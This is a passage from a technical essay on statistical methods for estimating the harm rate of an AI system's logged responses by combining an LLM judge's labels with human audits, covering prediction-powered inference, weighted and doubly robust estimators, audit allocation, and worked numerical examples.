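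Despite this equivalence, the interval has a different meaning in survey sampling than in PPI. Survey sampling treats the population as fixed, so the only randomness is in which responses are selected for audit. This fits our definition of θ as the harm rate of one particular log. Correlated responses then don't invalidate the standard error, as long as responses are selected individually and the company only wants the rate for this log. PPI treats the responses as independent draws from an endless stream of traffic. A company that wants to predict next month's harm rate needs something closer to that view, but it then can't count forty similar responses from one user as forty independent pieces of evidence.

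Survey sampling also offers tools that most PPI software lacks. Post-stratification divides the audits into groups, such as languages or ranges of the judge's score, and weights each group's result by the group's known share of the log. Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a fixed number of audits between groups assigns more to those where the judge's errors vary most. Responses then have unequal selection probabilities, so the estimate must weight them. A routine check is to compare the judge's flag rate in the audits with its flag rate in the log, since a large gap suggests that the random selection did not work as intended.

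Mozer is especially concerned about comparisons between groups. Suppose a company corrects the flag rates of an old and a new model with one pooled correction from both sets of audits. The correction cancels when the company subtracts one rate from the other, so any difference between the judge's errors on the two models remains. As with error rates borrowed from an old model, more audits will not reduce this bias, but a separate correction for each model removes it. A similar problem arises if the judge's provider updates it between the labelling of the audits and of the log. Mozer says such updates often happen without notice.

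PPI extends the same correction to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, while survey statisticians have mostly studied averages and totals. It can use predictions from a language model that reads raw text, so it doesn't need a table of census variables or an explicit statistical model. The analyst chooses λ deliberately, and accessible software is available. PPI++ is one of the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimators, which Robins and colleagues developed for missing data in 1994. These estimators can also handle audits that are not a simple random sample.

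### How much real judges have saved

The most discouraging evidence comes from a study that Lyu and Thompson published in October 2026. Workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. The study compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 of these ratings. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 97.9%, for a Llama model that gave almost every response the same score.

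PPI can remove errors of that size, but it adds little precision when the judges predict the human ratings poorly. Even after recalibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in those ratings. The factor 1 − ρ² is therefore at least 0.915, so the standard error can fall by at most 4.3%. Lyu and Thompson checked this by hiding most of the ratings and estimating the averages from the rest. With the judge at full weight, the standard deviation of the estimates was up to 1.8 times that of estimates from the human ratings alone. With a tuned weight, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times as large, and the 95% intervals had coverage of 92% to 96%.

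Part of this result may be due to disagreement among the workers rather than to the judges. Each response had only one rating, so if two workers would have disagreed, no judge could have reliably predicted which rating it would get. The same limit applies to harm labels, so the more reviewers disagree about a policy, the fewer human audits any judge can save.

A case study of agent safety was more favourable. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) describe GLIDE, a Python library for these methods, and test it on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had labelled 52.5% of the conversations unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%, and its labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers kept 100 expert labels and hid the rest.

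Intervals from the judge alone almost never had the stated coverage, while PPI++ intervals came close to it at every confidence level tested. At the 90% level, PPI++ intervals were 16% narrower than intervals from the 100 expert labels alone, about as narrow as 143 expert labels alone would give. Applying PPI++ within each of five application areas, such as finance and programming, raised the equivalent number of labels to 157. The formula with 1 − ρ² predicts intervals 19% narrower, rather than 16%, because it assumes a very large log. Here there were only 468 other conversations, so the judge's average over them was itself uncertain.

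These savings would not carry over to rare harms. The figures in GLIDE's *Case Study*, the notebook behind the experiment, imply that the judge flagged 92% of the unsafe conversations and 36% of the safe ones. At a harm rate of 0.2%, a judge with those error rates would have a ρ² of 0.003, so 2,000 audits combined with its labels would give about the same precision as 2,005 audits alone. The judge would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic than on a safety benchmark, but it would need to raise far fewer to help much.

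The notebook also drops any conversation on which the judge gave no verdict. This could be a serious mistake in a harm log, because a judge may be most likely to refuse when the content is worst, and dropping those conversations changes θ. The company can instead count a refusal as a flag, since the estimate is unbiased for any judge.

### Recalibrating a judge's scores

Some judges return a score instead of a flag, and the score may be on an unsuitable scale. In April 2026, van der Laan and van der Laan proposed using the audits to learn a curve that turns each score into a predicted human label, then averaging the predictions over the whole log (*"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*). If the curve is a straight line, the result matches PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic calibration allows any curve that never falls as the score rises, and in large samples it is at least as precise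 as any other rescaling that keeps the scores in order.

They tested this on public benchmarks for language model evaluators. To estimate how often people preferred a model's answers, with 100 human labels, PPI with raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.495. The human labels alone had an error of 0.0014, about 350 times smaller. Linear calibration brought the error with the judge to 2.4% below that of the labels alone. On a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, the reduction was 9.8%. With 400 labels, the reductions were similar, at 2.6% and 10.5%. Most of the benefit of calibration therefore came from avoiding the large error that raw scores produced, which tuning λ would also have avoided.

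The standard Python package for PPI++ keeps λ between 0 and 1. The best λ for a useful yes-or-no judge always lies in that range, but the best λ is above 1 when a judge's scores are too bunched together. On three scientific datasets, van der Laan and van der Laan got a lower error without the limit in 29 of 30 comparisons.

More flexible curves need more labels. In simulations with 20 labels, intervals based on isotonic fits contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each labelled example out of the fit used to predict it raised coverage to between 91% and 93%, but widened the intervals.

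Calibration adds nothing for a judge that only flags, because a straight line can already fit two values perfectly. A score can be much more informative than a flag. Suppose that 1,500 of the 6,590 flagged responses in the invented log had high scores, and that 80% of those were harmful. The other 5,090 would include only 400 harmful responses. Using each group's harm rate as the prediction would remove 49% of the variance instead of 19%, and the standard error would fall to 0.071 percentage points. However, a random sample of 2,000 responses would include only about three with high scores, far too few to estimate their harm rate. The company would have to learn that rate from earlier audits, or audit more flagged responses than a random sample would include.

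## Audits drawn with known, unequal probabilities

A random sample of 2,000 responses from the invented log contains about 13 flagged ones, so a company that wants to learn more from its reviewers will send them a larger share of the flagged responses. Suppose it draws 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged responses, at random within each group. The reviewers find 60 harmful responses among the flagged and one among the unflagged. The plain PPI correction is (61 − 248)/2,000, or −9.35%, and adding the flag rate of 0.659% gives an estimated harm rate of −8.7%.

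The plain correction fails because false alarms make up 9.4% of these audits but only 0.5% of the log. An impossible estimate is at least easy to recognize as wrong. With 15 flagged responses in the sample instead of 13, the estimate would average 0.13%, which looks plausible but is a third too low.

### Dividing each error by its selection probability

The company knows how it drew the audits, so it can undo the imbalance. It audited 248 of 6,590 flagged responses, a selection probability of 3.8%, so each one stands for about 26.6 flagged responses in the log. Each unflagged audit, with a selection probability of 0.18%, stands for 567. The weighted estimate is

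θ̂ = F + (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

In this audit, the 188 false alarms stand for 4,996 in the log and the one missed harm stands for 567. The estimated number of harmful responses is 6,590 − 4,996 + 567 = 2,161, or 0.216% of the log.

The method is called inverse-probability weighting, and the proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. Over repeated lotteries, Rᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so the average of Rᵢ/πᵢ is 1 for every response. The estimate therefore averages to

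F + (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) = F + θ − F = θ

As with random audits, the proof holds for any judge, however inaccurate, but it requires every response's selection probability to be above zero and correctly recorded. If reviewers skip some selected responses because they are long or unpleasant, the recorded probabilities no longer match the actual chances of being audited. If nobody recorded the probabilities, the company has to estimate them, which calls for a doubly robust method.

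The standard error of the harm rate follows from a short formula, but the formula for other quantities, such as the relation between harm and response length after adjusting for language, can take some work to derive. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, avoid the derivation with a bootstrap. The analyst resamples the rows of the log many times, recomputes the weighted estimate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They prove that these intervals are valid in large samples however bad the predictions are. They also give a faster version for large logs, and versions for stratified audits and for audits of whole clusters.

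### The best split between flagged and unflagged responses

With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged audits, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(θ̂) = a²/n₁ + b²/n₀

where a is the flagged group's share of the log times the standard deviation of its human labels, and b is the same product for the unflagged group. In the invented log, a is 0.659% × 0.429, or 0.28 percentage points, and b is 99.341% × 0.020, or 1.99 points.

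Moving one audit from the unflagged to the flagged group lowers the first term by about a²/n₁² and raises the second by about b²/n₀². At the best split these changes cancel, so n₁/n₀ = a/b, which is Neyman's rule from survey sampling. For 2,000 audits, the rule gives 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged, with a standard error of (a + b)/√2,000, or 0.051 points.

| Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error (percentage points) |
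|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,987 | 0.090 |
| 248 | 1,752 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.199 |

Random auditing without the judge has a standard error of 0.100 points and would need about 7,700 audits to reach 0.051. The team in the last row, which spends nearly all its time on flagged responses, would find far more harmful responses than any other team in the table but have the worst estimate of the harm rate.

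Harms that the judge missed account for 88% of the variance at the best split. Auditing all 6,590 flagged responses would reduce the standard error only from 0.051 to 0.048 points. Each missed harm that the audit finds raises the estimate by 0.057 points, and about half of such audit samples contain none. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is therefore unreliable, and the company needs methods that work when audits find very few harms.

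Neyman's rule requires the harm rate in each group, which the company does not know before the audit, but a rough guess will do. If the company's guess for the unflagged group is four times too high or too low, the standard error rises from 0.051 to 0.052 points.

A judge that returns scores allows finer groups. Splitting the unflagged responses by score can help more than splitting the flagged ones, which contribute little of the variance. When the harm is rare, the most useful scores are therefore those just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose half of the 400 missed harms were among the 1% of unflagged responses with the highest scores. Treating that 1% as a third group would lower the standard error to 0.041 points.

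### Setting the probability from the judge's uncertainty

Instead of forming groups, a company can give every response its own selection probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the weighted estimator above and ask which probabilities minimise its variance. If a separate random draw decides each audit, the part of the variance that depends on the probabilities is proportional to the average of (Y − f)²/π. For a fixed expected number of audits, this average is smallest when

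π ∝ √E[(Y − f)² | X]

The company should therefore audit each response with probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar responses. In the best case across data from polling, census and protein research, this method needed over 80% fewer labels than random labelling without a model.

The split the rule gives depends on the choice of f. If f is the raw flag, a false alarm counts as an error of 1, and the rule assigns 447 reviews to flagged responses, for a standard error of 0.057 points. If f is the harm rate in each group, 24% for flagged responses and 0.04% for unflagged ones, the typical errors shrink to the standard deviations in Neyman's rule. The split is then the same as Neyman's, with 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged responses, and the standard error is 0.051 points.

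The company cannot know the judge's typical error, so it needs a substitute. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the label is 1. This is risky for rare harms, because a judge may assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to responses it mislabels. Suppose its probabilities for unflagged responses are so close to 0 that each response has a one in 100,000 chance of being selected. Reviewers would then see about ten unflagged responses. In 99.6% of samples they would find none of the 400 missed harms, and the estimate would be close to 0.16%. In the other 0.4%, each missed harm they found would add ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.63 percentage points, six times that of random auditing.

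Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the rule with random selection. If half of the 2,000 audits go to responses chosen at random from the whole log, every response has a selection probability of at least 0.1%, and one missed harm can add at most 0.1 points. In the example, the standard error falls to 0.064 points.

The proportion of the mixture can also be tuned. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) define a continuous path of rules from purely uncertainty-based to purely random, all with the same expected number of audits. They estimate the judge's squared error for each response and use these estimates to calculate the variance at each point on the path. Because the estimates may be wrong too, they choose the point with the lowest variance under the worst errors in those estimates within a set limit. They prove that in large samples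 the tuned rule is never worse than either end of the path, provided the best point can be estimated consistently.

Li and colleagues tested this on approval ratings from a post-election survey, using a model deliberately trained on too little data. Uncertainty-based sampling did worse than random sampling, while the tuned mixture did better than both. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness by learning a smooth, low-variance selection rule from the uncertainty scores.

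When harms are rare, there is little data for tuning the audit probabilities. The variance depends mostly on how often the judge misses harm in unflagged responses, and auditing 1,752 of these responses finds fewer than one miss on average. Setting a minimum probability before the audit is safer than estimating one from so few cases.

### Simple groups as the standard of comparison

Forming groups by the judge's score or confidence is an old survey method, and it doesn't require calibrated scores. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines it with PPI and shows that it can narrow the intervals substantially. But how the audits are divided between the groups matters a great deal.

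Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which was 80.54%. They grouped the answers by the model's self-reported confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with the same number of labels in every group, 2.46 with labels in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman's rule using the true variances. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. The equal split did worse than that because it took too few labels from the few large groups that contained most of the answers.

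Neyman's rule added almost nothing there because wrong answers were common, but in the invented log it cuts the standard error from 0.090 to 0.051 points.

Choi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of a large error at any sample size. The bound requires only each group's share of the log and the number of audits in each group. For the best split in the invented log, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 3.2 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, which is valid but too loose to be useful for a rate of 0.20%.

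Sampling by group also provides much of the error reduction that the PPI correction would. All flagged responses have f = 1 and all unflagged ones have f = 0, so f doesn't vary within a group and the correction can't reduce the error further. The weighted PPI estimate is then the average of the harm rates found in the groups, weighted by each group's share of the log. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap with scores that vary within groups. They split each dataset into ten groups by score and audited each in proportion to its size. On human preference data, sampling without these groups had 7% to 62% more squared error. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

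Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu and colleagues used the scores to predict where human labels would vary most, and tested the resulting allocation on 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. Squared error fell for 13 systems, by up to 50%, and rose for six, by up to 72%. In one of those six, the scores in the top group were close to 1, so the method cut that group's audits from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

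The robust method beat its random-selection version on 18 of the same 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten groups on only four. The original active method beat proportional sampling on seven. A company should therefore compare any elaborate selection rule with proportional sampling from simple groups, not with a random sample. I expect unequal allocation to remain worthwhile for rare harms, but harm rates from past audits are a better basis for it than the judge's confidence.

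### Learning from earlier audits

Reviewers rarely work through a fixed list. A team may run a small pilot and then do more audits in the groups where it found harm. This is sensible, but it biases a plain average of all the audits in each group.

Suppose 2% of the responses in one group are harmful. The team audits a pilot sample of 50, stops if it finds no harm, and audits another 450 if it finds any. The pilot finds nothing in 36% of cases, and the estimate is then zero. In the rest, the extra audits pull any unusually high pilot result back towards 2%. The pooled estimate therefore averages 1.3%, which understates the harm rate.

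Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their 19 systems. When they used a pilot to set later audits and pooled all the labels, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of only 75% to 91%. Pooling still gave a lower squared error than proportional sampling for 14 systems. Of two unbiased ways of combining the same labels, one gave a lower squared error than proportional sampling for one system and the other for none, so the apparent benefit of the pilot depended on accepting the bias.

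The simplest valid remedy is to use the pilot only for planning and leave its labels out of the estimate. Zrnic and Candès offer a sequential method that includes them. The company goes through the log once and decides whether to audit each response in turn, using a judge and a selection rule that it may update after every audit. It weights each audit by one over the selection probability at that moment. Given everything seen so far, R/π still averages 1, so each step is unbiased even though the steps depend on one another. A central limit theorem for martingales, which are sequences of this kind, then gives the interval, as long as the selection rule eventually stabilizes.

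A single pass has the drawback that the company cannot return to a response it passed over before it knew where to look. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, allow it to go back. Audits take place in waves, and each wave can draw from every response that is still unaudited. For two waves, the weight that replaces R/π is

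W = c × R₁/π₁ + (1 − c) × [(1 − R₁)/(1 − π₁)] × R₂/π₂

where R₁ and R₂ mark selection in each wave, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities used. The company fixes c in advance, for instance at 0.25 if it plans 500 audits in the first wave and 1,500 in the second. Given the results of the first wave, R₂/π₂ averages 1. That leaves (1 − R₁)/(1 − π₁), which also averages 1, so W does too, whatever the company learned from the first wave.

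Kluger and Bates prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples if the selection probabilities in every wave stay below a fixed maximum and above a fixed minimum that does not shrink as the log grows. This is much less reassuring for a company that audits 2,000 of a million responses, because its selection probabilities average only 0.002. Such a company should simulate its own design before relying on the interval.

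### Checking the results while audits continue

Deciding when to stop an audit is a separate issue from adaptive selection. A 95% interval has 95% coverage at one moment chosen in advance. If a team computes a new interval at ten evenly spaced points during the audit, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is about 19%. A team that stops as soon as the interval falls below a release threshold gives itself repeated chances to pass because of such a miss.

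A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true value. The team can therefore look at the results as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) build one for adaptive audits in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. Their method uses past audits to predict each response's human label and that label's standard deviation. It then selects responses for audit with probability proportional to the predicted standard deviation, subject to a minimum probability for every response.

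The interval comes from a betting argument. For each possible harm rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets, audit by audit, that the rate is wrong. If the rate is correct, the weighted audits make every bet fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The confidence sequence consists of all the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. The method assumes that responses are independent draws from a stable stream and that human labels are free of error, but it assumes nothing about the accuracy or independence of the judges.

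In a simulation with three judges and a true rate of 50%, the selection rule needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random auditing to reach an interval 6 percentage points wide, when both used the same inference method. Selecting by the judges' uncertainty did about as well as random auditing, and selecting by their disagreement did clearly worse. On Chatbot Arena votes, the full method needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

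The 10.4% should not be taken as a forecast for rare harms. At a rate near 50%, almost every human label is uncertain, so choosing which items to audit gains little. In the invented log, the best split needs 68% fewer audits than random selection with the same group-based estimate. But Gao and colleagues audited up to a fifth of their data, and none of their tests had a rate near 0.2%. The gambler must also keep each bet small enough to survive the worst possible audit, so weights in the hundreds would make the interval narrow slowly.

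Being able to stop at any time also makes the interval wider. At the end of the simulated stream, the confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide, while an ordinary interval computed once from the same number of items was 3.4 points wide. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the confidence sequence would need roughly two and a half times as many labels to match the ordinary interval. A company that reports once a month on a fixed date has no reason to accept the extra width.

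### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has sampled content with unequal probabilities in daily production for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the system, which estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. An older safety model gives each item a risk score. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability, so the risk score affects the estimate's precision but not its average over repeated samples.

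Selecting items by score as well as by views, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In a simulation, making selection proportional to the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share of violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates remained unbiased.

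An LLM labels these daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items, and human labels are used to check it in three ways. Policy experts label a reference set that the LLM must pass, Pinterest compares the LLM's results with majority votes of three reviewers before it launches a metric, and reviewers check a random part of each daily sample. The weighting removes the bias from selection, but the published interval is still for the rate according to the LLM's labels.

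Pinterest normally reports that rate without correction. It switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction if the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or if the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest weekly change the team wants to detect. Under Pinterest's planning formula, that change is about 1.5 times the standard error of a daily estimate. A bias just below this size would reduce the daily interval's coverage of the human-labelled rate from 95% to about 68%. Such a bias may be acceptable for tracking trends if it stays constant, but not for stating the level of harm.

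Pinterest already collects the data needed for a better interval. It draws the human-checked items from the same probability design, so their overall selection probabilities are known. It could treat these items as the audits and the LLM's labels as f, then use the weighted estimator to correct the daily rate. The interval would be wider because it would depend on the much smaller number of human labels, but it would cover the rate that human reviewers would find.

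## Audits chosen by an unknown rule: doubly robust estimation

Pinterest can correct for its own sampling because it knows the probability of drawing each item. Many companies have a year's worth of human labels but no record of these probabilities. Reviewers may have worked through a queue that someone sorted by topic, followed up a news story about medical advice, and then spent two weeks on a new language. The log shows which responses they audited, but not the rule for choosing them.

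If the selection depended only on things the log records, such as topic, language, date and the judge's score, the company can correct for it by estimating the selection probabilities from the log. Most PPI methods make no such correction. Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, compare nine methods that combine predictions with true labels, including their own, and six of the nine assume that the labelled cases are a completely random subset.

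The company first has to find out what could have influenced which responses the reviewers audited, by asking them and checking old queue settings. A feature needs to go into the models only if it is related to both selection and harm. Suppose reviewers audited more on Mondays, but Monday's responses were no more harmful than others with the same topic and judge score. Leaving out the weekday then causes no bias, and including it would only make the weights more variable.

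### Combining two models

X stands for everything the log records about a response, including the judge's label or score. The company can use X in two ways.

The company can fit an outcome model, m(X), which gives the harm rate among responses with record X. This might be a logistic regression or a set of decision trees, with the judge's score as one input. The company fits the model on the audits, predicts a label for every response in the log and averages the predictions. Alternatively, it can fit a selection model, π(X), which gives the probability that a response with record X was audited. It can fit this model on the whole log because it knows which responses were audited. It then weights each audit by one over the estimated probability, as in the previous section.

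The doubly robust estimator uses both models:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [ m̂(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))/π̂(Xᵢ) ]

The hats on m and π mark fitted versions, which may be wrong. The first term is the predicted label. The second term is zero for an unaudited response. For an audited one, it is the prediction's error multiplied by the number of responses the audit represents.

This is the general form of the AIPW estimator, and plain PPI is the special case in which m̂ is the judge's label and π̂ is the same for every response. Song and colleagues point out that, because π̂ is constant, PPI is not doubly robust when auditing depends on recorded features. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a version with estimated probabilities that can use the LLM's rating directly as the prediction. If the judge is biased, the outcome model is then wrong, and the estimate relies entirely on the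 selection probabilities being right. Fitting m on the audits lets the company try to correct the judge's bias first.

When only a few features matter, post-stratifying by those features is enough. Models become useful when there are too many combinations of features to count separately.

### Why one correct model is enough

To find the bias, treat the two fitted models as fixed and consider all responses with the same record X. Reviewers audited a share π of them. Because selection depends only on X, the average human label among those audits is m. The correction term therefore averages π(m − m̂)/π̂. Adding the prediction m̂ and subtracting the true rate m gives

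bias at X = m̂ + π(m − m̂)/π̂ − m = (π − π̂)(m − m̂)/π̂

and the bias of the whole estimate is the average of this product over the log. If the outcome model is correct, the second bracket is zero for every response. If the selection model is correct, the first is. Either way the bias disappears, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both models are wrong, an error in m̂ does the most damage where π̂ is too small, because the correction is then multiplied by too large a weight.

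The derivation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of response had some chance of an audit. If nobody ever reviewed responses in Portuguese, no audited response can represent them, and the outcome model can only extrapolate their harm rate from other languages.

### An example with medical questions

Suppose 10% of the unflagged responses in the invented log are about medicine, and the judge missed harm in 0.22% of these and in 0.02% of the rest. The true harm rate among unflagged responses is then 0.1 × 0.22% + 0.9 × 0.02% = 0.040%. Reviewers were worried about medical advice, so half of the unflagged responses they audited were medical.

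An outcome model that ignores topic predicts the average rate in the audits, 0.12%, for every response. This is three times the true rate.

Now suppose the analyst fits a selection model with topic as a feature, but the software pulls the estimates towards equal probabilities, as many fitting methods do to avoid overfitting. The fitted model implies that 30% of the audits were medical, when in fact 50% were. Each medical audit then gets 50/30 of its proper weight, and each of the others gets 50/70. The weighted estimate is

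0.1 × (50/30) × 0.22% + 0.9 × (50/70) × 0.02% = 0.050%

This is fairly close to the truth, partly by luck. The medical part is too large and the other part is too small, so the errors partly cancel.

| Outcome model | Medical share of audits in the selection model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores topic | Not used | 0.12% |
| Not used | 30% (wrong) | 0.050% |
| Ignores topic | 30% (wrong) | 0.072% |
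| Uses topic | 30% (wrong) | 0.040% |
| Ignores topic | 50% (correct) | 0.040% |

Combining the two wrong models gives 0.072%, which is worse than using the wrong weights alone. The bias formula shows why. For medical responses, the outcome model is 0.10 percentage points too low and π/π̂ − 1 is +0.67. For the rest, the outcome model is 0.10 points too high and π/π̂ − 1 is −0.29. Both products are positive, so they add up:

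0.1 × 0.67 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.032 points

With a correct rate for flagged responses, this bias would raise the estimate for the whole log from 0.20% to 0.23%.

The weights should add up to about N, the number of responses in the log, but in this example they add up to only 81% of it, which is a warning sign. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. The weighted and combined estimates are then both 0.061%, so the outcome model no longer makes the estimate worse, but it doesn't improve it either.

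### When both models are slightly wrong

In practice, both models will be wrong to some degree. Bang and Robins (2005) argued for using doubly robust estimators routinely because they offer "two chances" to get a nearly correct answer. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this claim on a simulated population in which both models were wrong, but neither badly. Four hidden variables determined each outcome and the chance of observing it, and the analyst saw only distorted versions of them.

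An analyst running standard checks would have had little reason to change either of the wrong models. In one sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and its predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model. Yet none of the doubly robust methods in the study did better than averaging the outcome model's predictions. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". Methods that divide by estimated probabilities were especially sensitive to errors in the selection model when some of those probabilities were small.

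This was a single artificial population, and they do not claim that it represents every missing-data problem. Still, the result suggests that a company should calculate separate estimates from the outcome model, the weights and the combination of the two. A gap larger than chance would explain, like the one between 0.12% and 0.050%, means that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because two models that leave out the same feature can give the same wrong answer.

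### A consistent estimate can have a bad interval

As the number of audits grows, a doubly robust estimate approaches the true harm rate if at least one of the two fitted models approaches the truth. The 95% interval needs further conditions to be valid, although people often assume that double robustness is enough.

*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of the theory, splits the estimate's error into three parts:

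- sampling noise, which would remain even if both models were perfect, and which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n
- an overfitting term, which arises when the same data serve to fit the models and to calculate the estimate
- the bias, which is the product of the two models' errors

The usual interval accounts only for the sampling noise. It is valid in large samples if the other two parts shrink faster than 1/√n, because they then become negligible relative to the noise. Here n can be the number of audits, provided the audited share of the log does not shrink towards zero.

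Suppose the outcome model is wrong and stays wrong, while the selection model is flexible and improves slowly, with its error halving each time the number of audits grows 16-fold. The bias then also halves each time, so the estimate is consistent. But 16 times as many audits cut the standard error to a quarter, so the bias doubles relative to the standard error:

| Audits | Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
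|---|---|---|
| n | 0.5 | 92% |
| 16n | 1 | 83% |
| 256n | 2 | 48% |

The estimate keeps getting better while the interval gets worse.

If both models' errors halved at each step, the bias would fall to a quarter of its previous value, the same rate as the standard error. Errors that halve at each step shrink at the rate n^(−1/4), which is why the literature usually requires both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). One may shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate.

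A correct selection model with only a few coefficients improves faster than this. Its error shrinks as quickly as the standard error, and the analyst can account for that error by bootstrapping the whole procedure, refitting both models each time. For flexible models, nobody can confirm from one set of audits that the condition holds. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which applies these methods to labels made by neural networks, acknowledges that convergence rates are unknown for large pre-trained networks, but says these networks appear to converge quickly when researchers tune them for one well-defined task.

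*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) weakens the condition. Its calibrated estimator has a valid interval in large samples if one model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), even if the other model never approaches the truth. The analyst doesn't need to know which model meets that rate. At least one still must, so the guarantee doesn't cover the combination that gave 0.072%.

The bias matters more in a larger audit. With 1,752 audits of unflagged responses, as in the best split from the previous section, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 0.041 points, so a bias of 0.032 points would be hard to notice. With 20,000 audits, the standard error would be about 0.012 points, and most 95% intervals would miss the true rate.

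### Known probabilities remove the problem

If the company sets and records the selection probabilities, as in the previous section, π̂ equals π, so the first bracket in the bias formula is zero however wrong the outcome model is.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives three conditions under which the estimate is exactly unbiased for the average human label in the log, at any sample size. The evaluator fixes the audit probabilities before auditing begins, decides each audit with a separate random draw, and uses an outcome model fitted without the response it predicts. The paper also develops a method that uses three judges and no human labels, but it recommends random human audits as the default whenever there is a budget for them.

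Gao and colleagues tested this protection in simulations. In one test they shifted the judges' scores upwards, and in another they made all the judges fail together on about 8% of the items. The confidence sequences stayed valid in both tests because their validity came from the random audits.

Recording the audit probability π takes one extra column in a database, so a company that is still auditing has little reason to omit it. Methods that estimate π are for labels already collected without it.

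### Cross-fitting

The bias formula treated the fitted models as fixed. They are not fixed if the company fits them on the same audits that it uses for the correction. Cross-fitting, the remedy already described for λ, solves this too. For the doubly robust estimator it has four steps:

1. Divide the log at random into, say, five folds, with about a fifth of the audits in each.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit the outcome model on the audits in the other four folds, and the selection model on all responses in those four.
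3. For every response in the fold set aside, calculate m̂(X) + R(Y − m̂(X))/π̂(X).
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, then average the N values. Their standard deviation divided by √N is the standard error.

When responses are correlated, all the responses of one user belong in the same fold.

Without this, in an extreme case, a very flexible outcome model could memorise all 2,000 audits of a random sample. Every error Y − m̂ would then be zero, so the correction would vanish and the estimate would just be the average prediction. If the model predicted harm for 0.2% of the log and none for the rest, the calculated standard error would be 0.0045 percentage points, compared with 0.10 from the audits alone. The interval would be about a twentieth as wide, although the model might be badly wrong about responses it had not seen.

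Milder overfitting has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Song and colleagues measured the damage with data on house prices at 46,418 locations. They estimated how prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length, using a prediction model and 1,000 labels from the main dataset. In one version they trained the model only on external data, and in the other they double-dipped by also training it on the 1,000 labels. They repeated this 200 times and built 90% intervals.

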